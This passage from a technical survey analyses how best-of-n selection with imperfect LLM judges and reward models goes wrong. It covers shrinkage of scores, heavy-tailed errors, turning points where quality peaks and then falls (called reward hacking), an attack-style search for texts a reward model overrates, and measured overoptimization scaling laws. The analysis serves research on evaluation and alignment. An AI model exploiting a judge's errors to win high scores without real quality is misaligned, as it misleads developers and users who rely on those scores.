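The factor from a single run was imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21, so the correction is more reliable for an average over many winners than for one winner. The errors in this experiment came from having few questions, as in benchmark selection. Such errors are close to random, which fits the model, but an LLM judge's errors may be less random.

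### What happens to the agreement rate

Developers more often measure a judge by its agreement rate than by its shrinkage factor. Suppose the judge accepts an output if its score is above some bar, and the output is acceptable if its quality is above the same bar. Best-of-n returns the highest-scored output whether or not the judge accepts it.

If quality and error again both have a standard deviation of 1 and the bar is 2, only 2.3% of ordinary outputs are acceptable. The judge's agreement rate is then 93% on random outputs but 42% on best-of-16 winners. Lowering the bar to 0 makes half of ordinary outputs acceptable without changing the judge's errors, and the agreement rate becomes 75% on random outputs and 94% on best-of-16 winners.

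| n | Bar at 2: judge accepts the winner | Bar at 2: winner is acceptable | Bar at 2: agreement | Bar at 0: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% | 93% | 75% |
| 4 | 28% | 7% | 76% | 81% |
| 16 | 73% | 17% | 42% | 94% |
| 64 | 99% | 33% | 33% | 98% |
| 1000 | 100% | 65% | 65% | 99.9% |

With the bar at 2, the judge's 93% agreement on random outputs comes almost entirely from rejections. It rejects 92% of these outputs, and 99% of those rejections are right because acceptable outputs are so rare. It accepts the other 8%, and only 18% of those acceptances are right. Among best-of-16 winners, it accepts 73%, and 22% of those acceptances are right, slightly more than for random outputs. The agreement rate still falls because acceptances, which are mostly wrong in both groups, make up most of the judge's verdicts on winners.

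Because of shrinkage, an output with score s has an expected quality of s/2, so it is more likely than not to clear a bar of 2 only if its score is above 4. Between 2 and 4, the judge accepts outputs that probably aren't good enough. Few random outputs land in this range, but the average best-of-16 winner does, with a score of 2.50. The agreement rate is lowest, about 31%, at around n = 32. It recovers as more winners score above 4, reaching 65% at n = 1000, where the average winner scores 4.58.

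With the bar at 0, no such range exists. Any score above 0 means an expected quality above 0, so an acceptance is always more likely right than wrong. The judge is least reliable on outputs with scores near 0, and selection moves the winners' scores away from 0. The agreement rate on winners is exactly (n + 2^−n)/(n + 1), which gives 75% for both one and two samples, 81% for four and 94% for sixteen.

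More generally, if the bar is a distance b above the generator's average, the judge's acceptances are wrong more often than right when the score, measured from that same average, is between b and b divided by the shrinkage factor. Agreement is lower on winners than on random outputs when selection moves many outputs from safe rejections into this range, which happens only if ordinary outputs seldom reach the bar. For best-of-16 with equal spreads, the two agreement rates are equal when about 26% of ordinary outputs are acceptable. Agreement is worse on winners if acceptable outputs are rarer than that, and better if they are more common. The precision of the accept/reject judge depended on the solve rate in much the same way.

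Selection can still improve outputs when the agreement rate is lower on winners. With the bar at 2, best-of-16 raises the share of acceptable outputs from 2% to 17%. The harm comes from trusting the judge's verdict and treating 73% of the winners as acceptable, or from quoting the 93% as the chance that the verdict is right.

The developer could also correct the verdicts by accepting a winner only if its score is above 4. Agreement on best-of-16 winners then rises from 42% to about 83%. But a judge that rejected every winner would do almost as well, because 83% of the winners are unacceptable. Shrinkage stops the judge from overrating winners, but it can't make the judge better at telling good winners from bad ones.

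### If quality or error is not normal

Real judges will violate some of the assumptions behind these results. The assumption of normality matters most at the top of the ranking, where best-of-n picks its winners, and it is also hardest to check there.

A judge with a fixed scale can't produce normal errors, because its scores stop at the maximum. On a 10-point scale, once several answers score 10, extra samples mostly add ties, and both the apparent gain and the real one level off earlier than the table suggests. Quality may not be normal either. In Hu and Tang's experiments, a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, and the normal model overestimated how reliable the scores were. Its predictions of the fraction of the measured advantage that was real were off by 0.064 on average. When Hu and Tang replaced the normal curve with the actual distribution of the rewrites' effects, the average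 error fell to 0.034.

Many reference labels only record whether an answer is right or wrong, so quality takes just two values. If the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a normal curve with the same spread, and right answers score higher on average, then a higher score always means better odds that the answer is right, and more samples still help. If the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, the very highest scores can belong mostly to wrong answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly prove that selecting harder can lower quality when errors have a heavier tail than the normal curve, meaning that very large errors are more common.

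### If the error depends on quality

The model assumes that the judge is as likely to overrate a bad answer as a good one. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption but keep the normal curves. If c is the covariance between quality and error (positive when the judge overrates good answers more, negative when it overrates bad ones more), the shrinkage factor becomes

(σ_q² + c) / (σ_q² + σ_e² + 2c).

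With equal spreads this is one half for any c, so half of the winner's apparent gain is error, but the size of the gain changes with c. With both standard deviations at 1, a best-of-16 winner has an average quality of 1.25 when c is 0 and 0.88 when c is −0.5, because errors that favor weaker answers cancel part of the differences in quality before the judge ranks the answers.

As long as quality varies more than the error, the factor stays positive and selection still helps. If the error varies more, the factor can turn negative. For example, with a quality variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5, the factor is −0.25. The highest-scored answers are then worse than average, and every additional sample makes the winner worse. A judge could behave like this if it strongly preferred long answers on prompts where long answers were mostly padding.

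A real judge's errors can heavily favor weaker answers over stronger ones. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) compared scores from OpenAI's GPT-5 with reference scores on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate responses from Llama models. When one response was a full point better than another on the reference scale, the judge scored it only 0.18 points higher on average.

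A judge that squeezed all its scores into a narrow range would still put the responses in the right order, so selection suffers because the scores are also noisy. Combining the 0.18 with Landesberg's correlation of 0.27 between the two sets of scores within a prompt gives a shrinkage factor of about 0.4. A response that the judge scored 10 points above the prompt's average, on its 100-point scale, was therefore on average about 4 points above the prompt's average on the reference.

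The judge's errors on different answers can also depend on each other. Errors that all the answers share don't affect which one wins, so Hu and Tang's model separates them from the errors that differ between candidates. In their loops the shared part was between 40% and 56% of the error variance, mostly because every candidate faced the same current version and the same questions. Putting the whole error variance into the formula would therefore overestimate the curse. Counting near-identical answers separately would also overestimate it. If ten of sixteen samples make the same argument in slightly different words, the judge will probably make about the same error on all ten, so the system is effectively choosing among about seven answers.

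### If prompts differ

The formulas describe one prompt, but developers usually measure a judge on many prompts at once. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores came from differences between prompts. Some prompts had better responses than others, and the judge's scores reflected this. The correlation between judge and reference was 0.47 across all responses, but 0.27 within a prompt.

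Best-of-n never compares answers to different prompts, so only the 0.27 correlation matters for selection. The normal model predicts that a judge with this correlation will get 27% of the improvement that perfect selection would give. Using the overall figure would raise that prediction to 47%. Landesberg measured 21%, which is fairly close to the 27% predicted, and the judge's many tied scores probably account for part of the shortfall. The four responses came from several Llama setups rather than from repeated sampling of one model, so the figures may differ in ordinary best-of-n.

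A judge may also be noisier on some prompts than on others. Suppose quality has a variance of 1 on every prompt, while the judge's errors have a variance of 0.2 on half of the prompts and 1.8 on the other half, so the average error variance is still 1. Best-of-16 winners then have an average score of 1.9 and an average quality of 1.6 on the easy-to-judge prompts, compared with 3.0 and 1.1 on the hard-to-judge prompts.

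The winners with the higher scores are therefore the worse ones, even though selection has improved the answers on both kinds of prompt. A single shrinkage factor of one half would put the winners at 1.0 and 1.5, still in the wrong order. This matters whenever a system compares winners across prompts. For example, if it sends only the lowest-scoring winners to a human reviewer, the reviewer would mostly see answers from the prompts where the judge was reliable, and the overrated answers would go straight to users.

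## When the highest scores are the least reliable

In the normal model of the last section, more samples always give a better answer. That result depends on how often the judge makes very large errors. If such errors are more common than exceptionally good answers, an extremely high score usually comes from an error.

### How an average answer gets an extreme score

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its average. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, so extreme values are rare but not vanishingly rare. The normal distribution has a light tail.

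Suppose an average answer has quality 0 and a good one has quality 2. To score above 10, the average answer needs a judge error above 10, while the good answer needs one above only 8. For three kinds of judge error, the table shows how many times as likely the good answer is as the average one to score above a given cutoff.

| Judge's errors | Cutoff 5 | Cutoff 10 | Cutoff 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
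| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 4,700 | 80 million | about 10^86 |
| Exponential, average 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Power law, chance of an error above x is 1/x³ | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.06 |

If the judge's errors are normally distributed, a higher score is always stronger evidence of quality. If they are exponential, a score of 100 is no better evidence than a score of 10. If they follow a power law, the evidence weakens toward nothing as the score rises, because an answer that needs an error of 98 to score 100 is almost as likely to get that score as one that needs an error of 100.

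Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of the third row. As the cutoff rises, the expected quality of the answers above it returns to the generator's average, which is what a random pick would give. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The judge's error is independent of quality.
- Quality has a finite average.
- The error is "subexponential", which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. If two independent errors add up to a very large total, almost all of the total nearly always comes from one of them.
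- Quality has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. The chance that quality exceeds t, multiplied by t^p for some p above 1, must become negligible next to the chance that the error exceeds t.

Quality on a bounded scale always meets the second and fourth conditions when the error is subexponential. But Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality has no upper limit and the error's tail is light enough, expected quality grows without limit as the cutoff rises.

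These theorems describe a rising cutoff, but drawing more samples has a similar effect because the winner's score keeps rising. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) derive the limits of best-of-n in *Whether or Where?* for cases where quality is bounded and independent of the judge's error. As n grows, the winner's quality approaches the maximum if errors are normal, levels off somewhere between the average and the maximum if they are exponential-type, and returns to the average if they are heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, if any n beats a random pick, quality must peak at some n and then decline.

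El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through an example of the middle case, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the judge's errors are exponentially distributed with an average of 0.25, expected quality under their formula rises from 0.5 to about 0.77 as selection gets stricter, after which further selection neither helps nor hurts.

A suggested rule of thumb for power-law errors limits how selective a judge should be, based on the correlation between score and quality. At a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% of outputs can be counterproductive, so the limit is about best-of-2. A correlation of 0.99 allows selection down to the top 14%, or about best-of-7. Safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. Under normal errors, by contrast, a judge with a correlation of 0.71 keeps making better picks as the number of samples grows.

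The winner's quality can be slow to return to the average, though. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from Student's t distribution, whose tails get lighter as its degrees of freedom increase. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the winner's quality peaked and then fell before n = 512 at every correlation they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512, even though the theorem guarantees that it will eventually fall. A heavy tail therefore matters only if it is heavy enough to affect the winner's quality at the n a system uses.

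### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues' theorem, like the basic normal model, assumes that errors are independent of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi work through an example without this assumption, in which worse answers tend to get larger errors. Quality has a minimum of 0 and an average of 1, and the error has a heavy, power-law tail.

In this example, the expected quality of high-scoring answers falls to 0, the worst possible value, instead of returning to the average. This happens because the judge's largest errors are mostly on the worst answers. If one answer in a thousand scores above the cutoff, those answers have roughly a thousandth of the average quality.

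Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that, among answers with the same score, quality falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. This seems to contradict the rest of this section, but when answers are compared at the same n instead, the weight of the tail stops mattering for large n, and the winner's quality falls roughly in proportion to 1/n either way. The example is a special construction, so it proves that dependence can be this harmful but doesn't show how often it is.

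El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which expected quality falls without limit. Their judge's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but the thickness of the tail varies with quality. A developer could check that a judge was unbiased and equally noisy on good and bad answers and still miss the problem.

Dependence between the judge's errors and quality can also make the winner worse without heavy tails. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normal but have a larger spread at some levels of quality than at others, the winner's quality approaches the level where the spread is largest as the number of samples grows. For example, if a judge scored clear answers consistently and confused answers erratically, the highest scores would eventually go to confused answers. They simulated six cases in which errors were widest on the worst answers, and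 the winner's quality began to fall within 512 samples in four of them. The largest fall was almost two standard deviations of quality and left the winner worse than a random pick. In one of those four cases, quality fell even though the judge's ranking accuracy was 0.83.

### The tails of real reward models

Most direct measurements of tails use reward models' scores rather than their errors, because measuring errors requires reference labels for a great many outputs. In 2024 Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia-1.4B and the medium-sized Starling-7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat were close to normally distributed, and so were the small model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

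They also ran a search method, originally designed to attack language models, to find texts that Starling overrates. The highest-scoring text it found got 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary output. The chat model would write that text with a probability of about e^−1340, so no best-of-n system would ever draw it. The search didn't cover every possible text, so higher-scoring texts may exist.

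Kwa and colleagues take light-tailed scores as strong evidence of light-tailed errors. But light-tailed errors that are independent of quality can't make quality fall, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already seen quality fall in experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

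Later work has added caution more than new measurements of tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) assumes a normal upper tail to predict how the top score grows with n. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that no earlier work it reviews, including Kwa and colleagues' paper, ran a pre-registered set of checks on its estimates, such as whether the estimated tail shape stays the same when the cutoff moves.

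A theoretical result makes best-of-n look safer than training against a reward model. If rewards are heavy-tailed, training can raise the average reward enormously while barely changing the model, by shifting it towards a few extreme outputs. Best-of-n can only choose from the outputs it samples. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (April 2026) shows that, for a class of tails that excludes power laws, the top score in best-of-n grows only like a power of log n. This limits how inflated the score can get, but the winner's quality can still fall back to the average.

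The most useful recent evidence comes from Gui and colleagues, who checked whether high-scoring answers were correct instead of studying the shape of the tail. They used public data on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt from each of four language models. Failures at the top of the score range were rare, and all of them were in code generation. With only 32 responses per prompt, the data provide little evidence about the top 1% of scores, which matter at larger values of n.

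They also generated 256 answers to each problem in two sets of maths questions and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models saw both question and answer, quality never fell by a statistically significant amount. The only clear failure came from the Tulu reward model when it saw only the answers to the MATH-500 problems. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was six percentage points lower at n = 256. The top 1% of answers by score went from being 5 points more accurate than average to 3 points less accurate. The odd input format seems to have caused this, because the drop was no longer statistically significant when they masked the question but kept its place in the input.

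These measurements come from reward models, whose scores have no fixed maximum. An LLM judge that marks out of 10 can't strictly have heavy-tailed scores, but best-of-n can still fail in the same way because it uses only the order of the scores. If a developer rescales heavy-tailed scores to run from 1 to 10 without changing their order, best-of-n picks the same answer as before, apart from ties. The result depends on how good the top-ranked answers are.

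### Precision at the top of the range

Iyengar derives a formula that needs no assumption about tails. With an accept/reject judge, the result is the average precision of everything the judge accepts (see the section on resampling). With best-of-n, the result approaches the precision of the highest score the judge ever gives, because as n grows, some output will eventually get that score and the winner will be one of the outputs that did.

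For example, suppose a judge scores 1,000 outputs. It gives 20 of them a score of 10, and 8 of those are correct (40%). It gives 180 a score of 9, of which 162 are correct (90%), and 300 a score of 8, of which 210 are correct (70%). The other 500 score 7 or less, and 120 of those are correct (24%). Half of all outputs are correct, and a pass mark of 8 gives a precision of 76%.

The chance that a best-of-n winner is correct equals the precision at each score times the chance that the winner has that score, summed over all scores. When several outputs tie for the top score, the system picks one at random.

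| n | Winner scores 7 or less | Winner scores 8 | Winner scores 9 | Winner scores 10 | Winner is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 18% | 2% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 35% | 51% | 8% | 75% |
| 8 | under 1% | 16% | 68% | 15% | 79% |
| 16 | 0% | 3% | 70% | 28% | 76% |
| 64 | 0% | 0% | 27% | 73% | 54% |
| 256 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 99% | 40% |

Rejection sampling with the same judge never succeeds more than 76% of the time. Best-of-8 does slightly better, but best-of-256 does worse than no selection at all. If 99% of the outputs scoring 10 had been correct, best-of-n would have easily beaten rejection sampling at large n. Iyengar calls it an empirical question whether precision among the top-scoring outputs is higher or lower than average precision.

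His data include one case of each. Both use Weaver, a score that combines the verdicts of many weaker verifiers, to choose among answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct 86% of the time with 4 samples and 93% with 64. Selecting by LLM judges' accept/reject verdicts gave a correct answer about 81% of the time. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct only about 43% of the time, below the 46–49% achieved with a single judge call per answer.

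Weaver and the single judge differ both as verifiers and in how they select outputs, so the GPQA result can't prove that Weaver's top scores are less precise than its other high scores. It does show that selecting by a score can work better than using the judges on one benchmark and worse on another, so a developer can't assume that one selection method will work everywhere.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, the kind with the larger spread eventually wins as n grows, even if it has the lower average. The highest scores can therefore be unreliable even when neither distribution is unusual.

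Suppose that correct answers score one point higher than wrong ones on average, and that the standard deviation of scores is 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. Two standard deviations above their averages, both kinds have the same score, and about one answer in 44 of each kind scores higher than that. If half of the outputs are correct, the highest-scoring of 60 samples is about equally likely to be correct or wrong, and with more samples it is more likely to be wrong. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, the two kinds have the same score only at four standard deviations above their averages, and it takes about 44,000 samples before the highest-scoring one is equally likely to be correct or wrong.

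Yano and colleagues estimate the rough scale of this crossing point as n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)), where the μ's are the average scores of correct and wrong answers and the σ's are the standard deviations. They warn that n* isn't the best n. The formula gives about 7 and 3,000 for these two cases, which is too low because it uses the √(2 ln n) approximation, which overstates how high the top score in a small sample will be. A small difference in spread can be harmless at any realistic n, while a larger one causes problems within a hundred samples.

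### At most one turning point, usually

The winner in the ten-point example gets better up to n = 8 and then gets worse. A theorem by Khalaf and colleagues states that, as n increases, expected quality either always moves in one direction or reverses exactly once.

The argument replaces each score with its rank u, the share of ordinary outputs that score lower, so an output with u = 0.99 beats 99% of them. The winner has rank below u only if all n draws do, which has probability u^n, so the winner's rank has density n × u^(n−1). If q(u) is the average quality of outputs at rank u, the winner's expected quality is

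∫ q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

Increasing n moves the weight steadily towards u = 1. In the ten-point example, q is 24% for the bottom half of the ranking, 70% for the next 30%, 90% for the next 18% and 40% for the top 2%. Because q rises and then falls along the ranking, the winner's quality also rises and then falls as n increases.

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded quality curve, but it doesn't hold for all of them. One counterexample is q(u) = u − u^10 + u^100, which rises until about the 77th percentile, falls until about the 97th and then rises again. The winner's expected quality is 0.42 at n = 1, 0.55 at n = 4, 0.45 at n = 28 and 0.92 at n = 1000, so it also turns twice. Gui and colleagues prove that the winner's quality can't have more turning points than the quality curve, so Khalaf and colleagues' conclusion does hold when the curve turns at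 most once.

That leaves four possible shapes for the curve of quality against n, the number of samples. Quality rises with every extra sample if higher-ranked outputs are always at least as good as lower-ranked ones. It falls from the start if the judge systematically prefers worse answers. In the third shape, which Khalaf and colleagues call reward hacking, quality rises and then falls because the judge ranks most outputs sensibly but is wrong about those at the very top. The n at which quality peaks is the hacking threshold, which is 8 in the ten-point example. Beyond it, quality declines while the winner's score keeps rising. The KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the outputs away from the generator's usual ones, also keeps rising.

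In the fourth shape, called reward grokking, quality falls and then rises as the number of samples grows. Suppose 60% of answers are correct in the bottom half of the judge's ranking, 30% in the next 48%, and 95% in the top 2%. This judge is usually wrong about ordinary answers but recognizes excellent ones. A random output is correct 46% of the time, a best-of-4 winner 37%, and a best-of-64 winner 77%. A developer who tested only best-of-4 would probably reject a judge that works well at best-of-64.

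A judge needs different abilities to pick well from a few samples than from many. Yano and colleagues show that going from one sample to two helps exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. Ordinary tests of judges measure something close to this. The result at large n depends on the very top of the ranking, where those tests have very few examples.

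Khalaf and colleagues demonstrated the rise and fall by building a faulty judge. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt with Pythia-1.4B and scored them with a reward model. They defined true quality as equal to the score, except among the highest-scoring responses, where they made quality fall as the score rose. Expected quality increased with n at first and later dropped, and the drop depended on how much of the top they reversed. The experiment shows that a small fault at the top is enough to cause the drop, but since they chose the fault themselves, it doesn't show how common such faults are.

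As n grows, rarer faults in the judge begin to matter. At n = 64, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of the ranking. If a judge is badly wrong about only one output in a thousand, and gives those outputs its highest scores, they win 1.6% of the time at n = 16, 6% at n = 64 and 63% at n = 1,000. A trial at n = 16 would almost certainly miss the problem. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of samples labelled, since a curve that rises up to n = 64 can still fall by n = 1,000.

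## Measured overoptimization as n grows

The turning-point theorem limits how often quality can change direction as n grows, but it doesn't determine where quality turns or how far it then falls. Researchers have measured both, mostly with trained reward models as judges. Instead of n, they usually plot quality against KL divergence, which measures how strongly best-of-n selects.

### Selection pressure grows with the logarithm of n

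The KL divergence compares the probability that best-of-n returns an output with the probability that a single random draw does. It is the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, averaged over the outputs best-of-n returns. The result is in nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7.

Best-of-n makes an output at rank u in the judge's ordering n × u^(n−1) times as likely as a single draw does. The logarithm of this is log n + (n − 1) log u. Among winners, log u averages −1/n, so

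KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Optimization pressure is 1.84 nats for best-of-16 and 5.91 nats for best-of-1000. Doubling the best-of-16 pressure takes about 106 samples, and each further nat multiplies the number of samples by about 2.7.

The formula is exact only if the judge never gives two outputs the same score. Ties reduce the divergence, so *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats the formula as an upper bound. The ten-point judge in the last section gave its top score to 2% of outputs. With a very large n, the system returns a random output from that 2%, so the divergence cannot exceed log 50, or 3.9 nats. An LLM judge with a coarse scale therefore applies less selection pressure at large n than the formula suggests.

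The square root of the KL divergence, written d, is a convenient horizontal axis for these curves. In the normal model, the winner's quality is proportional to m_n, the average of the highest of n normal draws, and m_n is close to √2 × d. For n = 16, m_n is 1.77 and √2 × d is 1.92. For n = 1000, they are 3.24 and 3.44. If judge errors were normal and independent of quality, the plot of quality against d would be nearly straight, so a bend in the curve is a sign that the normal model does not hold.

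### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring this curve requires knowing the true quality of a huge number of outputs, which would be very expensive to get from human raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. They used it to score pairs of answers, labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Best-of-n then picked the output with the highest proxy score, and they used that output's gold score as the measure of its true quality.

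A single large pool of answers to a prompt is enough to estimate the gold score for every smaller n. The estimate is the average gold score of each group's top answer by proxy score, taken over all possible groups of n in the pool. A pool of four answers has six possible pairs. The answer with the highest proxy score wins three of them, the second wins two and the third wins one, so the best-of-2 estimate weights their gold scores by 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6.

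For best-of-n, the average gold score followed a simple formula:

gold reward = d × (α − β × d),

where the generator's average counts as zero. The constant α is the slope at the start, and β determines how quickly the curve bends down. The peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). The reward returns to zero at d = α/β, which is four times as many nats as the peak.

The table uses invented values, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, to show what such a curve looks like in terms of n.

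| n | KL in nats | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.79 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The gold reward rises quickly as n grows, then falls slowly after its peak. Best-of-60,000 does about as well as best-of-4, and it would take about 24 million samples to bring the gold reward back to the generator's average. With a curve like this, a developer who overshoots the peak by a factor of ten wastes a lot of computing power but loses little quality.

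Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). They then tested it by running best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and report that it predicted the new results accurately. This is better evidence than a good fit to the original data, since many curves that rise and then bend would fit the first 6 nats.

The smooth curve is an average over many prompts, and single prompts can look very different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best-of-10 winner under a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best-of-100 winner was a sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, the winner described a pothole as a "structural vulnerability" and had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole answer above "A sponge", so its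 scores are also an imperfect substitute for human judgment.

### What the two constants depend on

Both constants changed roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's number of parameters. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves bent down less. This regularity let Gao, Schulman and Hilton predict a proxy's peak gold score from its size.

More training data also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but the two constants followed no clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

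Generator size had little effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter generator started from a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from selection. But the two curves peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy score and gold score was almost the same. This comparison covered only two sizes, so it could have missed a trend.

The formula for best-of-n doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton used it to train the generator against the proxy, the curve had a different shape, and both the rise and the fall took far more KL divergence. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, though it works as a scale within best-of-n because only n changes along the curve.

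### Why noise alone can't explain the fall

Regressional Goodhart alone can't make quality fall, as the section on judges that give scores explained, so either the errors weren't the well-behaved noise that the regressional model assumes, or another Goodhart effect was at work. Gao, Schulman and Hilton expect extremal Goodhart to be mainly responsible. As n grows, the winners look less like the answers on which the proxy was trained, and patterns that held in training stop holding. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

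The proxy's own score also rises roughly linearly with d, with a steeper slope than α. Under this interpretation, the difference between the two slopes is the regressional part, and the β term is the extremal part, which causes the eventual decline.

The curves don't prove this explanation, because heavy-tailed errors, or errors that depend on quality, can also make quality rise and then fall. The formula must also break down eventually, because it predicts that the gold reward will fall without limit. If quality has a minimum, the curve has to level off somewhere beyond the range tested so far.

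Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) later repeated the experiment in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using open models and up to 12,500 samples per prompt, or 8.4 nats. They had difficulty observing a decline with best-of-n until they flipped 25% of the training labels to match about how often human raters disagree with each other. With the noisy labels, changing the proxy's size or the amount of data produced the same trends as in the original experiment.

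They also trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds. The proxy with the highest validation loss, meaning it was worst at predicting comparisons held out from training, didn't overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found weak evidence that two proxies with equal validation loss would be equally robust. The newer result suggests that testing two similar judges on ordinary outputs doesn't reliably show which will remain robust under selection.

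### More preference data allows more selection

The original experiment left the effect of training data unclear, and a paper from September 2026 took up that question. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much improvement M comparisons can support if selection may move the output distribution by at most K nats. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows like

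√(min(log M, K)).

The theory assumes that the quality of each possible answer is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. K nats of selection can do about as well as picking the best of e^K random answers, which on average is at most σ√(2K) above the mean.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and because the qualities are independent, they reveal nothing about any other answer. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the judge knows something about at most 2pM relevant answers on average, and the best it can do is find the best of those. Combining the two limits gives

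gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-designed dataset can come within a constant factor of this bound. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once, which ranks the whole group. The bound also holds with noisy labels, although the constant factor then depends on the amount of noise.

For example, if p is 1%, then 3,000 comparisons can support at most 4.1 nats, which is about best-of-165. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 8.7 nats, or about best-of-16,000. Selecting beyond the limit can't raise the achievable gain, and it may lower the actual gain if the judge is imperfect.

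Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting K grow in line with log(pM). If K grows more slowly, the system misses some possible improvement, and if K grows faster, it risks overoptimizing. This advice determines n only loosely, because n is roughly e^(K+1) and a constant factor in K becomes an exponent in n. Their upper bound allows n to grow in proportion to M, while the dataset they construct supports growth only in proportion to √M. With 500 times as much data, the upper bound would allow 500 times as many samples, and the constructed dataset would support about 22 times as many.

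### How well the square-root law fits

The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Aouad and colleagues grouped each prompt's responses into 300 pairs, for up to 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats, and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached at any n.

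For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak reward across ten amounts of data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A curve in √M explained only 80.3% and a straight line in M 57.1%, so the returns to more data clearly diminish fast. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker, because the two functions have almost the same shape over this range. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, which was statistically indistinguishable, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, a statistical test did favor √(log M).

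Aouad and colleagues varied M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. Their larger datasets therefore covered more topics, and the experiment can't separate the effect of more topics from that of more comparisons. The law fit well even though the gold scores violated the theory's assumption of a normal distribution. The scores had a longer tail on the low side in all four prompts they examined.

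The law describes how high the curves get, but not whether they fall or level off after the peak. Aouad and colleagues fit it only to each proxy's highest point, which would be the last point for any curve still rising at n = 8,192.

In the theory, the gain levels off. The proxy in the proof is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so it already includes a Bayesian correction like the one Smith and Winkler recommended. A higher score from this proxy always means a higher expected gold reward, so a larger KL budget can't lower it. A real proxy isn't corrected in this way, so gold reward can decline, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured.

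### Does an imperfect judge have a best n?

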